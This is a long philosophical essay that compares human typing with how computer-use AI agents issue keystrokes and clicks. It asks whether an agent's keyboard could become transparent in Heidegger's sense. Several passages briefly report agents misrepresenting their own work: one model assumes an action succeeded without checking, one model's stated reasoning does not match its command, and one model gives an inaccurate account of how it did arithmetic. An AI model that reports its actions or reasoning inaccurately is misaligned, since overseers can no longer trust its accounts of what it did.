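Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, rejects the assumption, shared by McDowell and Dreyfus, that experts mostly act without reflecting. She argues that they often plan, monitor and deliberate while performing, and perform better for it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her evidence comes largely from her own dancing and conversations with other dancers. She describes deliberating about how to respond to the music, and whispering instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to stay focused. In her experience, dancing on autopilot is dull for the dancer and lacks spark.

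She also expects experts to think about what they are doing because even the best dancers make mistakes, and people at that level are usually determined to improve, which is difficult without noticing what one is doing. She doubts that the putting and dribbling experiments bear on this, since they made people attend to things an expert would normally have no reason to attend to.

Dreyfus could reply that a dancer who is deliberating is not dancing at her best, or that "whoosh" helps her get absorbed and is hardly a thought about movement. But if every sign of thought proves that the expert wasn't fully absorbed, no expert's report could count against him. A fairer objection is that Montero's evidence has the same weakness as Dreyfus's. Dancers might be as wrong about what guides their movements as batsmen are about their eyes, and they might think during a good performance without the thinking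 improving it.

### Meshed control

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed in 2016 that thought and automatic control work together in most skilled action, which they call meshed control. Automatic processes control much of the detail of an action, while conscious thought guides strategy, such as what to do next and how fast to go. People think more about what they are doing when the task is hard. A driver may plan dinner on an empty motorway but concentrate on the road in heavy rain, still without thinking about how to turn the wheel.

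The theory is meant to explain the experiments as well as the dancers. Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can do a second task while putting because a short putt on a flat surface gives them little to think about. They also argue that poor memory for a putt doesn't show that the golfer acted without thinking, since experts may attend to things other than the steps psychologists ask about. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions evidence that very experienced pilots analyse situations more than pilots with less experience, and so respond to problems faster, which supports a role for thought in difficult conditions.

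Dreyfus is closer to this position than his slogans suggest. In his response to McDowell, he accepts that there is always an "I" who plans and begins an overall action, such as going for a walk, and denies only that we experience this "I" performing the movements that contribute to it. Christensen and colleagues think that a skilled person keeps directing the action throughout, whereas Dreyfus thinks that at the best moments nobody is directing it.

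For typing, meshed control is the most convincing of these views. A tenant composing a letter to a landlord may choose each word with care while another process controls the keystrokes. But the theory is compatible with almost any mixture of thought and automatic control, so it needs to predict which details experts will think about. The two-loop theory does this for typing by placing the division between thought and automatic control roughly at the level of the word.

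### When the movement matters

Typists have much less reason than dancers to think about their movements, so Montero could be right about ballet without this telling us much about typing. A dancer's movement is what the audience came to see. A pianist's touch changes how loud a note is, and a slight difference in a golfer's swing can send the ball past the hole. But an M on the screen looks the same even if the typist strikes the key clumsily or with the wrong finger.

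Most typists are also not trying to improve. Montero herself distinguishes elite skills from everyday ones, and typing is an everyday skill for most people, no matter how long they have done it. Someone training for a typing competition might well think about their fingers during practice, and might benefit from it.

A dancer has time to whisper an instruction before a jump, but a fluent typist also works too fast to think ahead in units as small as a keystroke. This limits what a typist can decide, though individual keystrokes may still be intentional.

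### Whether a single keystroke is intentional

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Her main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house's water tank. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house, and all of these describe the same action. He may not have noticed that his arm is also casting a shadow on a rockery.

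Anscombe's test is whether we can ask the man "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason. The question doesn't apply if he can truthfully say he wasn't aware he was doing it, as with the shadow, but it still applies if he answers "for no particular reason". She compares this to asking how much money someone has in their pocket, which is a good question even if the answer is "none".

Suppose a tenant is typing a complaint to the landlord and is interrupted just after the last letter of "swim". That last keystroke can be described as complaining to the landlord, typing "swim", typing an M, pressing the key to the right of the N, or lowering the right index finger. If asked why they typed an M, the tenant can say that "swim" ends with one, but if asked why they used the right index finger, they may well reply, "Did I?" The keystroke seems to be intentional when described as typing an M, but probably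 not when described as lowering that finger. The description that mentions the N is harder to judge, because many typists would have to work out whether the M key is to the right of the N.

One could object that the tenant also works out the answer about the M, by spelling "swim" after the interruption. This matters because Anscombe thinks people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, as when someone writes with their eyes shut. When Logan and Crump secretly altered the words on the screen, typists often accepted the altered version as their own work, so what people say they have typed depends partly on what they see on the screen.

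But the typists did know which word they were trying to type, and that knowledge didn't come from the screen. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding, as when someone presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies. If he is right, a typist can type an M intentionally even if they can confirm it only by looking at the screen.

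One could also treat the keystroke as just a part of an intentional act, as a single step is part of a walk. Dreyfus would probably prefer this view, and it fits McDowell's explanation of what went wrong for Knoblauch. But a part can be intentional too. A walker asked about one step can say that it was on the way to the shop, even if they never chose that particular step.

Deciding, attending and being able to answer can therefore come apart:

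| Keystroke | Did the typist decide on it separately? | Did the typist attend to the key? | "Why did you press that?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beginner's W in "we" | Yes | Yes | "It's the first letter." |
| A skilled typist's K in a serial number | Yes, as a character | Hardly | "It comes after the 7." |
| The M in a fluent "swim" | Apparently not | Hardly | "That's how it's spelled." |
| The same M from a fast typist who watches the keys | Apparently not | Yes | "That's how it's spelled." |
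| An N typed by mistake in "swin" | No | Hardly | "I didn't mean to." |

The mistaken N and the fluent M are alike in the first two respects and differ only in the answer. McDowell's emphasis on what people can say about their actions helps us tell them apart, because Dreyfus's description of absorbed coping fits both keystrokes equally well until the typist notices the mistake. But being able to answer doesn't show that a thought about the M came before the keystroke, so McDowell's point is no reason to think the tenant decided to type it.

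Typists also keep some control over keystrokes that they don't choose one by one. In 1982, Logan asked typists to stop as soon as they heard a tone, and they usually stopped within a letter or two, even in the middle of a word.

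## How a computer-use agent presses a key

To enter a word, current computer-use agents normally issue one command containing the whole string, and ordinary software presses the keys. Agents sometimes issue a separate command for each key instead, and then, unlike a fluent typist, they make an explicit decision for every keystroke.

### From one screenshot to the next

The AI model in a computer-use agent reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a longer word or a bracket. It writes one token at a time. For each one, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses the scores to pick one and add it to the text. The model also accepts images.

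Suppose the tenant is looking for the old letter about the boiler, remembers only that it contained the word "swim", and asks an agent to type that word into the search box of a mail program. In the cycle described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, this would happen roughly as follows:

1. The program running the agent sends the model the tenant's request and a description of the available commands. If there is no screenshot yet, the model's first command may simply be to take one.
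2. With a screenshot as input, the model may write out some reasoning about what to do.
3. The model produces one or more commands with their arguments, such as "type" with the text "swim".
4. A piece of ordinary software, the handler, turns each command into mouse or keyboard events.
5. The program sends the model a new screenshot, and the model either issues more commands or reports that it has finished.

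Each round of input and output is one model call. OpenAI describes much the same cycle, as does Google's *Computer use*.

The model has no direct connection to the keyboard. In one of OpenAI's sample handlers, the "type" command passes its text to xdotool, a Linux program that generates key presses as if they came from a real keyboard. To type "Swim" with a capital S, xdotool also has to hold down Shift, which isn't part of the model's command.

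*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, condenses the cycle into one line:

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is the current view of the screen, and mₜ is whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps. The rule π, which is mostly the model, gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples its next action, aₜ, from these probabilities.

This formula uses a view of the screen from before the action. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents don't update an unfinished decision if the screen changes while the model is computing. If a pop-up takes over the keyboard just before the typing starts, "swim" may go into the wrong box, and nothing corrects this until the model receives another screenshot. The mistake may go unnoticed even then, because Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes that an action worked without checking. A typist,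 by contrast, usually slows down on the key after a wrong one.

### Strings, keys and points

The three developers' command sets are similar:

| What the command produces | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A string of text | type | type | type |
| One key or a combination | key | keypress | press_key, hotkey |
| A key held down | hold_key | none | key_down, key_up |
| A click | left_click | click | click |

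Of these, only the clicks involve a position on the screen. Google requires one, given as two numbers from 0 to 999, which the handler scales to the screen. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) lands 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. Anthropic makes the position optional, and a click without one lands where the cursor is.

Commands to type text or press a key don't need a position, because the input goes to whichever box or window has the keyboard focus. An agent can therefore type "swim" without any information about where the M key is, and even a command to press M gives only the key's name. The British typist's trouble with a French keyboard can't arise in the same way, because the handler finds the key.

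Handlers can also do more than the command specifies. Google's sample handler for "type" selects and deletes everything in the box before entering the new text, so typing "swim" involves three extra keys that were not in the model's command. In an earlier edition of Google's *Computer Use*, a single command clicked on a point, cleared the box, typed the text and, by default, pressed Enter.

A handler can also enter text without pressing any keys. In one of OpenAI's examples, when an agent "types" a visitor's name into a form, the handler puts the text straight into the field.

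### Counting "swim"

The number of steps depends on how the developer has set up the agent. If the search box is empty, a screenshot accompanies the tenant's request, and the agent doesn't have to press Enter, it must click on the box, type the word, and check the result with one last model call. The table leaves out the mouse events, which are the same throughout.

| | Agent that groups its commands | Agent with one command per call | Agent with one key per command and one command per call |
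| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Commands | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Tokens in the commands | about 65 | about 65 | about 160 |
| Keys pressed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Key events (down and up) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The token counts are estimates based on *GUI-PRISM* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model used an average of 31 tokens per action on phones and 33 on websites. Many of these are field names, brackets and other parts of the command format. The word "swim" itself is probably only one or two tokens, depending on the model's vocabulary.

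The estimates exclude any written reasoning, which can be much longer than the commands. They also exclude the input, where Anthropic's descriptions of its commands alone add about 4,500 tokens to each request.

A human typing "swim" also presses four keys, producing eight key events. As far as the evidence shows, the typist chooses the word once and doesn't explicitly choose the letters. In this respect, the typist resembles the agents that send the word as a string, not the agent that issues a command for every key.

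At 80 words a minute, the typist needs about half a second for the four keystrokes. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B took more than two seconds per action on their hardware, so it would need about five seconds to click and type. Nearly all of that time passes before the keys go down. OpenAI's sample handler sets xdotool's delay between letters to zero.

A programmer sets the interval between an agent's keystrokes. Psychologists could use the pauses between keystrokes to learn how typists group letters, but they could learn nothing about the model this way if it sent the word as a string.

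*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measured how computer-use agents spend their time over whole tasks. It tested two leading open-source agents of the time, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from a standard test of computer use. Carrying out the actions took 1.6% of Agent S2's time and 0.7% of GTA1's. Planning took 53% and 75% respectively, and most of the rest went on further model calls to review the last action or choose between candidate actions. Later steps took longer than early ones because each call included the history of all previous steps.

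*PastForward* (2026) found that the model took up 77% of the time per step on a recent phone. The rest was the wait between sending an action and getting the resulting screen.

### Reasons, commands and tokens

When people say an agent "decides" to press a key, they could mean that the model wrote down a reason, issued a command, or computed a token. These don't always happen together, and only the command is reliably a decision about an action.

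Google's newer models attach a written "intent" to every command, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." In Google's example, the intent comes after the coordinates. If the model generates the arguments in that order, it chooses where to click before it writes the intent, so the intent can't have guided that choice. In the earlier edition's example, a sentence about what the model will do comes before the command, so it could influence the command.

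Even when a model writes its reason before the command, the two may not match. Liu and colleagues give an example from the model GUI-Libra. Its written reasoning gave the next step as "specify Guangzhou as the destination", but the command it then issued was a click with no text. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had decided to type "Guangzhou".

A missing written reason is also weak evidence that the model did no reasoning. Anthropic's current models leave their thinking out of the visible output by default, and a developer has to change a setting to read a summary of it.

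An agent can issue a command without generating it as text. Liu and colleagues' system, GUI-PRISM, predicts most commands directly. It chooses one of 13 action types, such as a click or a key press, then a horizontal position from 512 possible values, then a vertical position based partly on the horizontal one. Ordinary software assembles these choices into a command. A click therefore requires no generated tokens, and neither does pressing Enter, because the system picks the key from a fixed list. It generates tokens only for open-ended text such as "swim".

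This click is still an explicit decision, even without a written reason or a string of tokens, because the command represents a click at a particular point before the click happens. A model can also produce the token "swim" in an essay without using a keyboard, so computing a token is not by itself a decision to press anything.

Tokens don't correspond to individual letters. If "swim" is a single token in the model's vocabulary, the model generates the word in one step, with no separate step for the M. A router's serial number would probably take more tokens than an ordinary word of the same length, because few of its character sequences are common enough to have their own token. This loosely resembles a typist who can type "swim" as a unit but has to type a serial number character by character.

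### Whether every keystroke is an explicit decision

The premise that every keystroke is an explicit decision is true of an agent that issues a command for each key. Anthropic's "key" command is mainly useful for keys such as Return and shortcuts such as Ctrl+S, but the documentation does not rule out using it four times to spell "swim". With Google's commands, an agent could use eight commands to spell the word, one to press each key and another to release it.

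An agent that sends "swim" as a string does not make a separate decision about each key press, though one could reasonably say that it has decided on the letters. The command represents the letter M before the handler presses the key, but so would a sticky note on which a typist had written "swim" before typing it. The note and the command both represent a word to type, and we wouldn't say that the typist had decided on each keystroke because of the note.

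Clicks fit the premise better, because an agent normally issues one command per click and the command usually includes the exact point. Even so, a double click is one command for two button presses, and Anthropic's "key" command can repeat a key up to 100 times. An agent that presses Tab four times this way has chosen the number of presses without deciding on each one.

Agents that write code are further from the premise. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write a short program that operates the computer instead of issuing separate mouse and keyboard commands. One call can then include loops and conditions. For example, the model could write a program that reads 200 names from a file and types each into a form. A few lines of code might produce thousands of keystrokes, and the names need never appear in the model's input or output. The agent would have decided to enter the names without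 choosing the letters or even the words.

### Fewer calls and prepared actions

Developers group commands mainly to save time. Anthropic's models can return a click, text to type and a request for a screenshot together. The developer's software should run them in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. If the click on the search box fails, the agent shouldn't type "swim" into whatever is active.

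The possible benefit of grouping depends on how often an agent can plan several actions from one screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues worked this out by hand for all 369 tasks in the test. They also found that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Grouping reduces the number of model calls, but it doesn't help an agent that is clicking in the wrong places. About 23% of the errors they found in GTA1 came from failing to locate things on the screen, and these failures could add as many as 30 steps to one task.

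Another way to save time is to prepare actions before the agent needs them. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) deals with events that stay on the screen so briefly that an agent often works out the right action too late. While the screen is idle, the model writes a set of conditions and an action for each. When a condition is met, the system carries out the prepared action without waiting for the model to write a new one.

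In trials where timing was critical, this raised the success rate from 50% to 79% without causing any incorrect actions. On a separate benchmark, the system did about as well overall as an agent that reacted in the usual way. Preparation helped most when the model could list the likely actions in advance. The model still decides explicitly, but it does so before the event and for a kind of event it expects.

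Some agents reuse what they did on earlier tasks. At the start of each task, Agent S2 looks up the most similar earlier experience in a database and adds it to the text it plans from. This step took about 3% of its time. But the agent still has to plan each step and find each button. For repeated tasks, Anthropic similarly suggests including screenshots and commands from successful attempts in the instructions.

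*PastForward* instead reuses parts of the model's earlier computation when steps recur, which is closer to doing a familiar step with less work. The method added only 0.1% to peak memory use on a small computer.

### Clicking without a written reason

Agents can also skip the written reasoning, which seems to do little harm to clicking. Liu and colleagues compared models on ScreenSpot-v2, a test with 1,272 examples in which a model has to locate something on a screen from a description. The results for four of them were:

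| Model | Tokens per example | Seconds per example | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Libra, with written reasoning | 202.6 | 12.3 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 45.5 | 3.1 | 92.8% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 10.7 | 1.4 | 95.9% |
| GUI-PRISM | 0 | 0.8 | 95.1% |

The table shows that a model can click accurately without producing any text first. The models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so these results don't establish that reasoning makes clicking worse.

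Choosing what to do next is harder than finding a button. *UI-AGILE* (2025) compared models that wrote out their reasoning with models that went straight to an action. The models without reasoning clicked slightly more accurately but did much worse on general agent abilities.

GUI-PRISM seems to perform better by skipping written reasoning. It chose the correct next action 71.0% of the time on phones and 44.5% on websites, compared with 66.2% and 43.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and was about three to four times as fast. However, these tests compare one action at a time with a recorded answer. An agent that does well on them could still fail at a long task, where written reasoning might be most useful.

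Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 used fewer output tokens with a little thinking than with none, because they made fewer mistakes and had less to redo. The highest thinking setting added cost without making the models more accurate at operating interfaces. Google recommends lower levels of thinking for standard tasks.

In these cases, the developer chooses a level of thinking for the whole task. *iSHIFT* (2025) belongs to a line of work on "slow-fast" agents, which vary how much computation they use from step to step. Such an agent could click a familiar search box quickly and save the slower process for a crowded screen.

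## Whether an agent's keyboard could become transparent

A fluent typist's keyboard is transparent partly because the typist doesn't decide on each keystroke. It is therefore tempting to think that an agent's keyboard could never be transparent, for the following reason:

1. An agent operates a computer only through explicit decisions, in the form of commands.
2. An explicit decision represents a key or a position on the screen as an object.
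3. If an agent represents something as an object, that thing has not withdrawn.
4. So the keys and the cursor are never transparent to the agent.

The first premise is roughly true of current agents, although an agent that writes a program to produce keystrokes may choose very few of them itself. The other two are more doubtful.

### Commands about text

The second premise seems false for the most common way of entering text. A command to type "swim" specifies a word but no keys. It is about what should appear in the search box, much as the tenant's intention is about the letter to the landlord. The command would be the same if the handler put the word straight into the box.

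This reply may prove too much, because if the agent would issue the same command without a keyboard, it is unclear whether the agent is using one at all.

A command to press Enter identifies the key by its function. An agent can issue the command without any information about the key's position or size, which is nearly all the information the customer counting keys in the shop has.

Clicks fit the premise better because their coordinates, such as (450, 120), look very much like positions in what Merleau-Ponty called objective space. But a click command represents the position of its target, here the search box, and leaves out the cursor, which is the effector the agent moves. Someone reaching for a mug similarly aims at the mug and not at their own hand. The target of a click may itself be an effector, such as a button.

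The third premise is true by definition in the "not separately decided" sense, but in the "unattended" sense the typist copying a serial number is a counterexample. Rumelhart and Norman's model of typing is a stronger objection to the premise. In that model, each keypress schema specifies the position of its key, so the typist uses a representation of the key even when thinking only about the sentence.

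One could answer that only the representations in a decision count, not those in the mechanism that carries it out. That is reasonable for typists, who can't consult the schemata. In an agent, it is harder to say where the decision ends and the mechanism begins. When GUI-PRISM picks the position of a click directly, the position appears in a command that anyone can read. But it could still be more like the angle of a typist's finger than something the typist has considered.

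*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument, which would apply whatever commands an agent issued. It claims that attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token influences the processing of others, work only in the present-at-hand mode because they treat tokens as objects with measurable properties. But how a mechanism works does not establish how the whole system encounters things. Neurons in a monkey's brain also respond to measurable features of a rake, and nobody infers from this that the rake is present-at-hand to the monkey. The paper says it uses Heidegger's terms as analogies, so its claim may be less strict than it sounds.

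### Pengi

Philip Agre, a researcher at MIT, thought a machine could represent things without representing them as objects. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented a program that played a computer game without an explicit model of the game's world. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and has to keep it away from deadly bees, which the penguin can crush by kicking a block into them.

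The program Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, which pick things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. One was "the-bee-I-am-attacking". Different bees could fill this role at different times, and Pengi treated them all in the same way. A conventional program might have given every bee a name and a position and kept a map of them all. Agre roughly compared deictic representations to readiness-to-hand, and representations of particular objects to presence-at-hand.

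Pengi also did not need to plan its moves in advance. Chapman later defended it in *Penguins Can Make Cake* against a critic of similar systems, arguing that activity does not require plans.

If Agre was right, an agent could represent a key as "the-key-that-sends-this-search", and the second premise would fail even for single keys. A command to press Enter is fairly close to this kind of representation. Click coordinates are not, but the written intent that Google's models attach to a click describes the search box by its role.

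In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) traces Agre's approach to his own 1986 talk at MIT. He admits that he had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, namely equipment, whereas Agre saw that for its user a tool is a possibility for action. On Agre's view, a hammer lying in a drawer is not ready-to-hand.

Dreyfus still considers Pengi a dead end. When a block of ice is close to the penguin, the program follows a rule to respond, so it has no skill and learns nothing. Its programmers also decided in advance everything that could matter in the game. Dreyfus thinks this avoids the hard problem of how an agent in a changing world can tell what is relevant. Agre also didn't try to program the way people feel drawn to act by a situation and feel that their response is making it better or worse.

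Current agents escape some of this criticism. They operate websites their developers have never seen, and no programmer wrote a rule telling them to click on a search box. Training has given them something that deserves to be called skill. But using the same mail program a thousand times normally doesn't change the model unless a developer trains it further. An agent can look up notes on its earlier attempts, as Agent S2 does, but that is more like consulting a manual than like a typist's growing fluency. None of these improvements affects Dreyfus's point about feeling drawn to act.

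Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, admires Agre but doubts that anyone could program readiness-to-hand. Heidegger holds that human beings do not have a fixed set of properties and partly make themselves what they are by living. Masís concludes that human existence is not a program that hardware could run, and that anything someone could program would not be what Heidegger was describing. This version of the argument is close to true by definition, since no machine could count as evidence against it.

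Masís has better support in a lecture course where Heidegger denies ever having claimed that the essence of man consists in knowing how to handle knives and forks or use the tram. So handling equipment just as people do would not be enough to make a machine exist as people do. But this doesn't settle whether a knife or a keyboard could become transparent to such a machine.

### When the screen misbehaves

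Experimenters tested whether people leave a working mouse unattended by making it malfunction for a few seconds and looking for a shift of attention. A similar experiment could have an agent fill in a long form while the handler secretly dropped every E for part of the time. If the agent had not been attending to the keyboard, the fault should make it do worse at another task it was doing at the same time, or change what it could later report about the screen. Researchers could also check whether the model's internal activity carried more information about the keys during the fault than before. Attention weights alone would not show that the agent was attending to the keys, because a token can influence a computation without the agent attending, in the ordinary sense, to what the token stands for.

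Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this. Researchers have instead disturbed the screen in many ways and measured how often agents still finish their tasks.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without disturbances such as pop-ups, delays, shifts of focus and controls that responded in unexpected ways. Each agent tried each task three times in each condition, and one success was enough to pass. The disturbances reduced the pass rate by between 13.8% and 78.6%, depending on the agent. An agent that normally passed half the tasks would therefore have dropped to between 43% and 11%.

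The agents also took different steps when the task was disturbed. Wu and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn an agent's steps on the undisturbed task into its steps on the disturbed one. Even when an agent succeeded both times, the average was 0.81 changes per step.

It would be a mistake to treat this as the agents' version of a breakdown. An agent or a person may have to close a pop-up before clicking on what is underneath, whatever they were attending to. Agents can also take different routes on two undisturbed attempts, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the difference between such attempts. Each attempt ended after at most ten steps, so a disturbance could cause failure just by using up two or three of them.

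*ENVS* (2026) introduces a test in which a simulated second user does harmless things in other programs while the agent works. By design, this user types and clicks only in windows it opened itself, so the agent's own tools keep working normally. This is a good test of distraction, but it doesn't test how an agent responds to a broken keyboard.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the herding game in *AgentHijack*. They applied nine kinds of disturbance to 369 desktop tasks and examined how one fairly small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, went wrong. When they changed the screen's resolution, its clicks could miss their targets, much as the faulty mouse misplaced the pointer. When a simulated stray click opened a menu, the agent dealt with the menu instead of returning to the file it was creating. With no network connection, it kept trying similar actions.

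When a mouse malfunctions, its user usually shakes it or looks at it. In these examples, the agent shows little sign of turning its attention to its tools. That makes it harder to claim that the tools had been transparent beforehand, because a transparent tool should become noticeable when it fails. Carrying on with a broken tool is not a sign of absorption in the task. But these are selected examples from one model, and stronger models may well do better.

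Sun and colleagues try to solve the problem by adding an "onlooker", which checks the environment for errors before the agent starts and summarizes what the agent has been doing. The onlooker could help an agent discover a fault, but it would do so by monitoring, whereas a carpenter tends to notice a loose hammer without checking it.

It would also be useful to know whether agents get used to a particular screen, as people get used to their own keyboards. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) cites evidence that zooming in or out makes agents less accurate at locating things, but notes that researchers have studied artificial or temporary changes more than the lasting differences between people's apps. The lasting differences matter more for transparency, because a tool becomes transparent to a person through repeated use in much the same form.

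### What an agent can report

Skilled typists use details of the keyboard layout that they can't report. The evidence that they can't report them came from asking typists to fill in a blank keyboard. The same test would be useless for most language models. A model can probably place the M to the right of the N, because many texts describe the standard layout, but it doesn't use this information when it issues a command to type "swim".

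A better test would focus on something the agent does use, such as whatever led it to click at (450, 120). Researchers could ask the agent how it located the search box and compare the answer with the model's internal processing. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for clicks or key presses.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar for arithmetic in 2025, when they traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Its account was evidently based on how people explain addition. An agent's account of a click could be just as unreliable. GUI-Libra's written reasoning did not always match even the command that followed.

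A mismatch of this kind would show little more than that the agent can't report the details. A pocket calculator can't report how it adds either. Typists' poor recall is interesting because they can otherwise notice and describe what they do.

### The embodiment indicator

The usual tests of incorporation don't apply to an agent with no arm to misjudge. One could instead look for an after-effect, like the one in people who kept reaching differently after they put down a grabber. Suppose a handler moved every click 40 pixels to the right until the agent learned to compensate, and then stopped without warning. If the agent's clicks now landed 40 pixels to the left, the correction would have become part of how it acted, at least for a while. If the effect disappeared as soon as the agent lost the record of its earlier clicks, the agent had probably been getting the correction from that record.

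There doesn't seem to be a study of this either. Kira Miller's master's thesis, *An Eye for an 'I'* (2025), discusses an older result from a different kind of system. A program that had learned the video game Breakout struggled when somebody moved its paddle further up the screen, while people adapted quickly. Miller compares this to controlling one's own hand a metre from where it usually is. The result suggests that the program had learned to use a paddle in one place, a narrower skill than people seem to learn.

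Another possible test comes from research on consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have listed features that would make an AI system a better candidate for being conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) explains that they derive these indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, some of which have implications for AI that researchers can investigate.

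Their embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use this model in perception or control. A computer-use agent's outputs are commands and its inputs include screenshots, so it would need to represent something like the fact that scrolling down moves the page up, and use this to choose its next command or interpret the next screenshot. It would not need a physical body, because a system that controls a virtual body can qualify.

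A system can use such a model to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. The agent that Sun and colleagues studied had trouble with this, and when something else closed a window, it attributed the change to its own previous action. This is some evidence that the agent lacked such a model, but typists also took the blame for errors that a computer had inserted, and they surely have some model of what their keystrokes do. Good performance would not be conclusive either, since an agent might succeed by some other means. Researchers would have to look inside the agent to find out whether it has such a model.

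Even an agent that clearly met the condition might not have a transparent keyboard. A beginner hunting for the W expects a "w" to appear on the screen, and looks up to check. The beginner is modelling the effects of an output and using the model for control, while paying close attention to the keys and choosing each one. So meeting the condition doesn't establish that an agent uses a tool without attending to it or deciding on each movement.

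An agent that knows what a key does, and presses it for that reason, has not necessarily incorporated the keyboard into its body schema. Someone waiting for a lift presses the button because they know it will bring the lift, but the lift does not become part of their body. The body schema may well include a model of how movements affect what a person senses, but not every such model belongs to a body schema.

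### Withdrawal and mere absence

An agent can satisfy "not separately decided" most easily of the four senses, since it only has to send "swim" as a string. If an agent sends one key at a time, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity before the first key to find out whether it had already settled on the whole word. The timing of the keystrokes wouldn't show this, because it depends on the software.

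Neither a typist nor an agent chooses single keystrokes, but a typist can stop partway through a word. Once an ordinary handler has received the agent's string, the model can't influence it until the next call, so the agent has less control over its keystrokes than the typist does.

Suppose the tenant has cut a finger and dictates the letter to a flatmate, who types it in another room. The tenant doesn't notice the flatmate's keyboard, can't describe it, and doesn't decide on any of the keystrokes. The keyboard therefore seems transparent to the tenant in three of the four senses, which is absurd, because the tenant isn't using it. It is absent, rather than withdrawn from the tenant's attention. An agent that sends strings to a handler may be in much the same position.

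A more radical objection is that a tool can withdraw only if somebody experiences the work being done with it. An electric kettle does not attend to its thermostat when it switches itself off, but nobody would say that the thermostat had withdrawn. If an agent experiences neither the letter it is typing nor the keyboard, its keyboard is no more transparent than the kettle's thermostat.

Researchers can't currently tell whether AI systems experience anything. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that the question is intractable in its direct form, partly because no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted. The objection therefore doesn't rule out that an agent's keyboard is transparent, but it does show that anyone who calls it transparent in the phenomenologists' sense is making a claim about the agent's experience that they can't support.

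One way around this is to define transparency by a tool's role in the system. A tool could count as functionally transparent if the system acts through it and uses information from it for control, but that information reaches the process that decides what to do next only when something goes wrong. A typist's keys fit this description on the two-loop theory, because normally only the inner loop uses the feel of them.

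The functional definition rules out the kettle, which has no separate process for deciding what to do next. It also rules out the dictated letter, because no information from the keys reaches the tenant. For the same reason, it rules out an agent that sends a string and waits for a screenshot. But an agent could satisfy the definition if a fast process steered the cursor and corrected small misses, while a slower process chose the next step and received information about the cursor only when those corrections failed. The "slow-fast" agents that vary their computation from step to step don't quite work this way, but an agent that did doesn't seem especially hard to build.

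People can test the functional definition without first solving the problem of consciousness, but it leaves out most of what the phenomenologists wanted to describe. Heidegger's carpenter encounters the hammer while using it, and Dreyfus's expert feels drawn to act. A system could meet the functional definition even if the work didn't matter to it or appear to it in any way.

This also limits what experiments on agents could show. When Dotov and colleagues made the mouse malfunction, they could assume that the players were experiencing something, and they used the players' slower counting to argue about what it was. If an agent slowed down in the same way, the result would be evidence of how it divides its processing, but it could not show that the agent experiences anything.

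Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, raise a different doubt, which is whether language models are agents at all. They set three conditions for autonomous agency:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to keep going, and not because somebody else has set it a goal.
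- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, needs the sugar to survive, and changes its movement to get more. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model depends on people to maintain it, gets its goals from its training and its prompts, and mostly just reacts. They conclude that it carries out operations instead of performing actions. If so, the model does not type "swim" for a purpose of its own, and the keyboard is no more the model's tool than the hammers inside a piano are the piano's.

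They accept that language models only partly fail the last condition, since memory, planning and tools make a model less dependent on each prompt. Their case is also weaker in one respect for computer-use agents than for chatbots. They object that a model which handles images only analyses static ones, without the feedback loop in which an action changes what the agent senses next. A computer-use agent has such a loop, because it can scroll down to see the rest of a page and then act on what it finds. They would probably reply that the agent still isn't exploring for any goal of its own.

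A tool's transparency may not require all this. On the functional definition it doesn't, because a system could work through an effector without sustaining itself or having needs. On Heidegger's account it probably does require something similar, since he thinks equipment makes sense only within somebody's life, and the keyboard connects the tenant with the landlord, the boiler and a dry kitchen. Meeting the three conditions wouldn't be enough, though, because the bacterium meets them and it would be odd to say that its tail has become transparent to it.

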